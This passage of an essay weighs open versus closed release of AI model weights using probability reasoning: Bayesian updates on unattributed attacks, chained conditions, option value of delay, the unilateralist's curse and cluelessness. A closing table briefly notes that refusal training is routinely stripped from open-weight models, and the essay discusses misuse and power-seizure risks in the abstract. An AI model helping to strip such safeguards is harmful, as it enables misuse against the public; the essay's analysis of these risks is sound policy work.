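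credence in the alarming view = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.42

The absence of a confirmed attack therefore lowers the credence from 50% to about 42%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting credences, and how a confirmed attack would have changed them.

| Credence in the alarming view at the start | After silence | After a visible attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 63% |
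| 50% | 42% | 94% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |

On both views, silence was more likely than a visible attack, so it changes credences only a little. An attack would have changed them a great deal, especially for someone who had been calm. Longer silence would count for more. If two more periods of the same length had passed quietly, with the same chances in each, a credence that started at 50% would have fallen to 27%. But the chances would actually change as attackers learned to use the model and defenders repaired their systems.

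The result depends heavily on how many attacks become public. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 90% under the alarming view and 6% under the calm view, but investigators trace only one attack in three to the model behind it. The chances of a publicly traced attack are then the original 30% and 2%, and seeing no such attack lowers a 50% credence in the alarming view to 42%. If investigators traced every attack, seeing none would lower it to about 10%.

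### What distorts the record

Misuse of open models is especially easy to miss because developers have no records of private use, while Anthropic and OpenAI can detect and report some misuse of their own models. This is probably part of the reason that, as Lambert observed, known attacks mostly involve closed models. But security companies attract customers by reporting new threats, and Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to publicise an attack it could trace to GLM-5.3, so a spectacular attack would be less likely to go unnoticed than a series of ordinary thefts.

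Successful precautions also make the warnings that prompted them look mistaken. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, partners in Project Glasswing had spent nearly five months finding flaws with a comparable model. A quiet September therefore cannot show that Mythos Preview would have been harmless if it had become public in April, when those flaws were still unknown. But no one can credit the precautions for the quiet without knowing how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used. Delays can also have commercial motives. Brand notes that developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

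Forecasters on both sides have used vague wording that makes their predictions hard to prove wrong. Fasano and colleagues described an increase in attackers' capabilities without saying how many attacks would follow, and Lambert's "more or less fine" could cover a costly year of break-ins. A useful forecast about GLM-5.3 would give the probability that, by a stated date, at least two independent investigators will publicly attribute an attack costing more than a stated amount to the model. It would also give the probability that such an attack will happen but nobody will be able to attribute it.

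## How much confidence is warranted

The claim that open or closed development is safer is a forecast, so anyone who makes it can say how probable they think it is. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence turn out to be true. One claim about AI's future is not enough to test anyone's calibration. But both sides have made enough mistaken predictions since 2019 that confidence close to 0% or 100% needs an unusually strong argument.

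Few participants in the debate put a number on their confidence. *Open Source AI Models* (2025), a page on a personal website, gives a 55% chance that publishing the weights of leading models significantly increases existential risk. It leans that way because nobody can undo a release and determined misuse is hard to defend against. One reason it gives for doubt is that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which gave society some time to prepare. That gap has since roughly halved, so someone who relied on this reason in January 2025 should now be a little more confident that openness increases the risk. Stating a number makes such revisions possible, but the page doesn't define a significant increase, so nobody could score the estimate.

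### Chains of conditions

In the late-2010 online debate about forking, one participant said that open-source software would help stop a disreputable organisation from using AI to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Another replied that it would do so only if four conditions held, and estimated the probability of each.

| Condition | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| No AI suddenly improves itself far beyond all the others | 0.4 |
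| Sharing is so well enforced that no bad organisation can combine published code with secret improvements | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

Multiplied together, these give 0.002, or one chance in 500.

The defender of openness disagreed with most of this, particularly the second figure, which implied an 80% chance that some organisation would keep improvements secret. The defender thought 80% was far too low. But if secrecy is almost certain, the second condition almost certainly fails, and the product falls below 0.002. The defender still expected openness to lead to a more even balance of power, so the real disagreement was over whether the second condition is necessary.

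One argument holds that openness could prevent domination even if some organisations cheated, provided the cooperating group stayed ahead. On this view, sharing valuable work means giving up an advantage, so it is a credible sign of good intentions, and developers who share can recognise and help one another. An organisation that keeps its own work secret can use what they publish but gets no other help from them.

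The multiplication is also questionable. It is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each estimate already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Here the first and third are closely connected, because AIs can stay in balance only if none of them suddenly leaps ahead of the rest. So if 0.05 is the overall probability of a stable balance, the probability that both conditions hold is also 0.05, not 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the final figure rises from 0.002 to 0.005. However the conditions are connected, the final figure cannot exceed 0.05, the probability of the least likely one.

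Doubt about the list itself matters much more. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone has 70% credence that all four conditions are necessary, and thinks that if they are not, openness has a 0.4 chance of preventing domination. The overall chance is then:

0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.12

This is about 60 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the list is wrong. The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

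| Credence that all four conditions are necessary | Result if the chance of benefit is otherwise 0.1 | If it is otherwise 0.4 | If it is otherwise 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 2% | 4% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 35% |

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the general problem. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is giving its probability assuming the calculation is sound. The underlying theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or the expert could have made an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the actual risk. The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for which physicists had calculated a minute risk of catastrophe. A rough argument about the future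 of AI is much more likely to contain a flaw than a calculation in physics, so it can hardly ever justify a probability as low as one in 500.

The case for keeping AI closed also depends on chains of conditions. Ilya Sutskever's email about making OpenAI less open, which Willison reproduced, relied on a hard takeoff and two further conditions. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel examined a similar argument from a group that worked on AI risk. The group argued that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff, which would then probably produce a superhuman AI with values harmful to people. Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. If "probably" means 70% in each step, the conclusion has a probability of 49%.

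A 12% risk of extinction would still be alarming. A low combined probability is a good argument against the claim that a disaster will happen, but not against the claim that it is worth preventing. The same applies to the benefits of openness, since a 12% chance of preventing permanent domination would be very valuable.

Comparing 12% with certainty would also be a mistake. Closed development prevents domination only if a well-intentioned developer leads, keeps its lead, protects its weights and never abuses its position. With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 for these conditions, the chance that all four hold is 13%. Breaking only one side's case into conditions makes the other side look stronger than it is.

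### The value of waiting

A developer that is unsure about a model can often learn more before deciding whether to publish its weights. Waiting has option value because the developer can still publish the weights later but can never recall them once they are out. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards.

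Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being harmful, and that releasing it would bring the world a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. The developer can release the model now, or accept a loss of 1 to wait for a test and withhold the model if it fails.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
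| Wait for a test that identifies every harmful model | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |
| Wait for a test that identifies half of harmful models | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 1 | 4 |
| Wait for a useless test, then release anyway | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 1 | 1 |

Releasing the model now looks worthwhile because its value of 2 is above zero, but waiting for a good test is much better. Even an imperfect test is worth waiting for if it never fails a harmless model and catches more than one harmful model in six. Waiting for a useless test is worse than immediate release, so delay has value only if somebody uses the time to find something out or to improve defences. If each month of waiting reduced the value by 1, even a perfect test that took more than six months would not be worth waiting for.

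This calculation assumes that the developer can still choose at the end of the wait. One objection is that keeping a model closed can become irreversible too. Hibbard considered AI an ideal candidate for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, because the subject is too complex for most of the public to follow. Customers may also come to depend on the closed system, and its owners may use their profits to lobby against openness.

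To include this danger in the calculation, suppose there is a chance q that waiting makes openness permanently impossible, in which case the world would lose the gain from the release and a further 20 in freedom. With a perfect test, waiting is then worth 7 − 28q, which is better than immediate release if q is below about 18%. A single three-month delay is unlikely to create that large a risk, but a law that kept every powerful model closed for decades might.

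The other objection is that a rival may publish a similar model first. If the rival's release would bring the same gains and losses, and has probability r of happening during the wait, waiting for a perfect test is worth 7 − 6r. Immediate release is better only if r is above 83%. Developers who say that someone else will publish anyway may therefore overestimate how much competition weakens the case for waiting. A wait can also be useful even if a rival cuts it short. For example, partners in Project Glasswing repaired software in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

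All of these figures measure value to the world. A company may gain customers from a release while other people suffer most of the harm, so it may prefer to release the model immediately even if it agrees with every number in the table.

### Many developers and one mistake

Waiting protects the public only while every developer with a comparable model waits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why getting everyone to wait is difficult even if they all mean well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects all of them, and each acts if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Everyone's judgment contains some error, so if the action is in fact harmful, the person who most overestimates its value may go ahead while the others hold back.

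If N developers each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful model as safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a harmful release can become likely even when each developer is usually right. The calculation doesn't assume that developers are selfish, careless or optimistic by nature, since their errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful.

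Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Releasing model weights is similar in that one person's decision is enough and nobody can reverse it.

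Publishing a model also increases the number of people who can make a mistake with it. One participant in the 2010 debate pointed out that if a developer published an almost finished AI, many groups would decide separately whether it had enough safety measures to switch on, and the hastiest group would in effect decide for everyone. This is the argument's strongest application to open weights, because only a few companies can train a leading model, but many more people can alter a published one and share the result.

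The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent, which is only partly true of AI companies, because they read the same research, hire from the same places and often use the same tests. If twenty developers fell into four groups, and everyone in a group relied on a single assessment, there would be four independent judgements and a 19% chance of release. If all twenty relied on one assessment, the chance would be 5%, though all of them might then publish together. Shared commercial pressure can raise the chance of release by making each developer more likely to underestimate the harm.

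Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe several ways to do so:

- Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may remove the disagreement, but the evidence can itself be dangerous to share, and informed people may still disagree.
- Each developer can allow for being the most optimistic one. A sensible bidder at an auction does something similar, because the highest bid often comes from whoever has overestimated the value the most. In one of their examples, the estimated benefit should exceed about half the size of a typical error if there are two deciders, and a whole typical error if there are four.
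- Developers can keep their own opinion but let a group decide, by obeying a law, holding a vote or acting only if they believe that most of the others would approve.

Under the formula's assumptions, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that a majority of at least eleven would make it is less than one in a billion. A real vote would be less reliable, because shared errors would affect many voters at once. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the developers may not be the right voters, because millions of other people would bear the consequences.

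Scientists have managed such restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers are in some respects more numerous, and they are more divided, with large profits at stake and rival governments behind them. A national law can bind the companies in one country, but the rules of the most permissive country would then set the limit for everyone.

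The same reasoning counts against giving many people a veto. If a beneficial release needed approval from twenty bodies, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocked it would again be 64%. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. An international system that kept a model closed until everyone agreed to release it would therefore help prevent harmful releases but make it more likely that beneficial ones were blocked.

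Some people who acted alone did a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider vote including the public might have supported the leak. They also accept that an overly deferential society needs more people willing to act alone. It is less obvious that AI lacks such people, since publishing a strong model brings fame and customers.

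### Effects that nobody can foresee

The expected values above assume that people can list the main outcomes and say how good or bad they are. That is difficult over ten years and may be impossible over centuries. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what they do. If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone choosing between open and closed AI by asking which leads to a better future.

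In *Cluelessness*, Greaves illustrates the worry with the example of someone who helps an old lady across a road. This slightly delays both of them and the people they meet afterwards. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of the help. These effects are likely to be much larger than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can say whether they will be good or bad.

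Greaves argues that such effects do not fade with time and probably do not cancel out in reality. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. And if 10,000 independent effects each made the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability, the total would on average be about 80 units from zero.

An act's unknown effects can still cancel out when someone is deciding whether to do it. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to the birth of a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can leave them out when comparing the two acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. The exact hour at which a developer uploads its weights also has unknown effects of this kind, and they give the developer no reason to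 prefer morning or afternoon.

Lenman objects that equal ignorance does not justify equal probabilities. The principle of indifference, which says that it does, gives contradictory answers if people apply it without restriction. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of the next book to come off a shelf could give "red" a probability of one-half, by treating the options as "red" and "not red", or one-tenth, by treating them as ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false but argues that some restricted version must be true. Without one, nobody could say that an unknown coin is equally likely to land on either side, and doctors could not draw conclusions from many medical trials.

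Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect one choice to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives away mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good, and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel.

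Openness in AI has the same structure, although Greaves does not discuss it. Publishing advanced models might prevent a small group from gaining permanent power, but it might also shorten the leading developer's lead and make a fatal accident more likely. The two arguments rely on different assumptions about politics, computer science and human motives, and someone who finds both plausible has no formula for combining them. Not knowing how to weigh the arguments is not evidence that they are equally strong, so it does not follow that the probability that openness is safer must be exactly 50%.

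Greaves describes one response, imprecise credences, in which a person holds a set of probability estimates because the evidence does not favour one over the others. Suppose that, on one estimate, publishing advanced models prevents permanent dictatorship in 2% of possible futures and causes extinction in 1%, while on another the figures are 1% and 2%. If both outcomes are equally bad, publishing is better on the first estimate and worse on the second.

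Greaves considers three rules for acting in this situation. A liberal rule permits any choice unless an alternative is better on every estimate, so the developer may either publish or withhold. A restrictive rule forbids any choice if an alternative is better on even one estimate, so it forbids both, even though the developer must do one or the other. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about whether either choice is permissible. The liberal rule is more workable, but it doesn't help the developer choose. Adding a small, certain benefit wouldn't settle the matter either. If publication also made software cheaper, and this was worth as much as a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction, the two estimates would still favor different choices.

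A sceptic could answer that people should act on their best single estimate, as they do with other uncertain decisions. Greaves allows that this may be right. This approach produces a decision, but two equally informed people could reach opposite conclusions, and the precise figure might suggest more knowledge than either has. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, the problem also affects ordinary acts and gives no special reason to hesitate about AI.

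A more practical reply is that some long-run effects are easier to judge than others. If a release clearly made human extinction more likely and brought no comparable benefit, we could call it harmful without tracing its effects through later centuries. Openness is harder to judge because both open and closed development could lead to catastrophe. Safety research mostly avoids this problem, so someone who is clueless about the long-run effects of publishing weights can still support publishing safety research.

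### Does doubt favour caution or freedom?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision may depend on who has to prove their case. AI Frontiers published opposing views on this within two weeks in August 2025. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, warned that the wide release of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether deliberate or through a breach, would effectively eliminate safeguards. AGI is AI that performs most tasks as well as a human expert. The later piece, the commentary that warned of digital feudalism, compared restricting open models to restricting speech, groceries, electricity and the web over unproven risks, which people would not accept.

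The commentary's proposal to weigh confidence separately from probability and severity can count the same doubt twice. Suppose an analyst thinks a release is equally likely to add no risk of catastrophe or a 10% risk. The expected addition is 5%, which already reflects the analyst's doubt. Cutting this to 2.5% because the analyst is only 50% confident would assume that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. That assumption may be justified, for example if the analyst's earlier warnings usually proved exaggerated, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify it.

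*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for the opposite rule, that the greater the possible disaster, the less proof a warning should need. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and several colleagues had warned that cold weather could cause a seal to fail, but had no large statistical trials to prove it. When doing nothing is just one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

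The earlier example of a release shows how the standard of proof depends on the stakes. With a gain of 10, a loss of 30 and no chance of further testing, the developer should withhold the model if the risk of harm is above 25%. If the loss were 990, the developer should withhold it if the risk is above 1%. Someone who demanded proof that harm was more likely than not would apply the same 50% threshold in both cases.

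The obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over a wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those claims usually concern advanced AI as a whole, and one more open model may add thousands of times less risk. The reply therefore works better for a policy on all leading models than for a decision about one of them.

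The argument also applies to the dangers of secrecy, since a small chance of permanent tyranny might justify opening models if a small chance of extinction justifies keeping them closed. Being cautious means avoiding the worst outcome, but people disagree about which choice makes it more likely. A general preference for freedom doesn't settle the matter either, because releasing a model can impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

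The burden of proof is better assigned according to who can obtain evidence and which mistakes people can correct. The developer knows its model best and can test it before anyone else, so it should have to produce evidence about dangerous abilities. If strong tests leave a serious danger unresolved, the developer can usually wait and still publish later. A government that wants to ban a whole class of models should have to show why narrower measures would not be enough, because a mistaken ban would affect many harmless systems and might be hard to repeal. Doubt can therefore favour both delaying a particular release and not imposing a general ban.

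### Confidence by time horizon

Bostrom judged the effects of openness separately for different periods, and wrote that questions about its long-term effects typically can't be answered definitively. In the short term, publishing existing techniques lets more people use them at little cost. In the medium term, a general rule requiring openness might reduce the profits that pay for research, so its effect on the speed of progress is unclear. One developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, and this effect is somewhat easier to predict.

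Confidence should usually fall as predictions reach further ahead, because they depend on more conditions and people get less feedback on whether they were right. But some long-term claims deserve more confidence than others, particularly those that hold whether the main danger is an accident or a tyrant. The percentages in the table are judgements based on the evidence and arguments available in December 2026, not measurements. Wide ranges show where equally careful people could disagree.

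| Period | Claim | Reasonable credence | Why not higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks after release | Someone will remove most of the refusals from a leading open-weight model that relies on refusal training | 95–99% | This has happened repeatedly and costs little; a new kind of safeguard could still surprise attackers |
| One year | An open-weight model will match today's best publicly available closed models on broad tests | 85–95% | Recent gaps have been a few months; a ban, a chip shortage or a change of policy by Chinese developers could widen them |
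| One to two years | Giving defenders several months with a new hacking ability before publishing it prevents more harm than it causes | 75–90% | Early access has exposed many flaws, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented |
| One to three years | Open-weight models will greatly increase novices' ability to make a biological weapon | 10–40% | The best laboratory trial found no clear gain, but it used models from 2025; later models are stronger |
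| Five to ten years | Keeping the most capable models closed at first will cause less harm from misuse and accidents than publishing them immediately | 60–80% | Testing and repair have clear value, but theft, copying and rivals' releases could remove much of the benefit |
| Five to twenty years | Publishing the weights of leading models will make it less likely that a small group seizes lasting power | 35–65% | Wider access weakens monopolies, but scarce computing power may leave control where it was |
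| Several decades | Sharing safety methods will have done more good than harm | 80–95% | It helps with most of the dangers that people fear; some methods may also make AI more powerful |
| Centuries | Publishing the weights of advanced AI will have made the future better than keeping them closed | No single figure; a range well to either side of 50% | Strong reasons point both ways, nobody knows how to weigh them, and no feedback will arrive in time |
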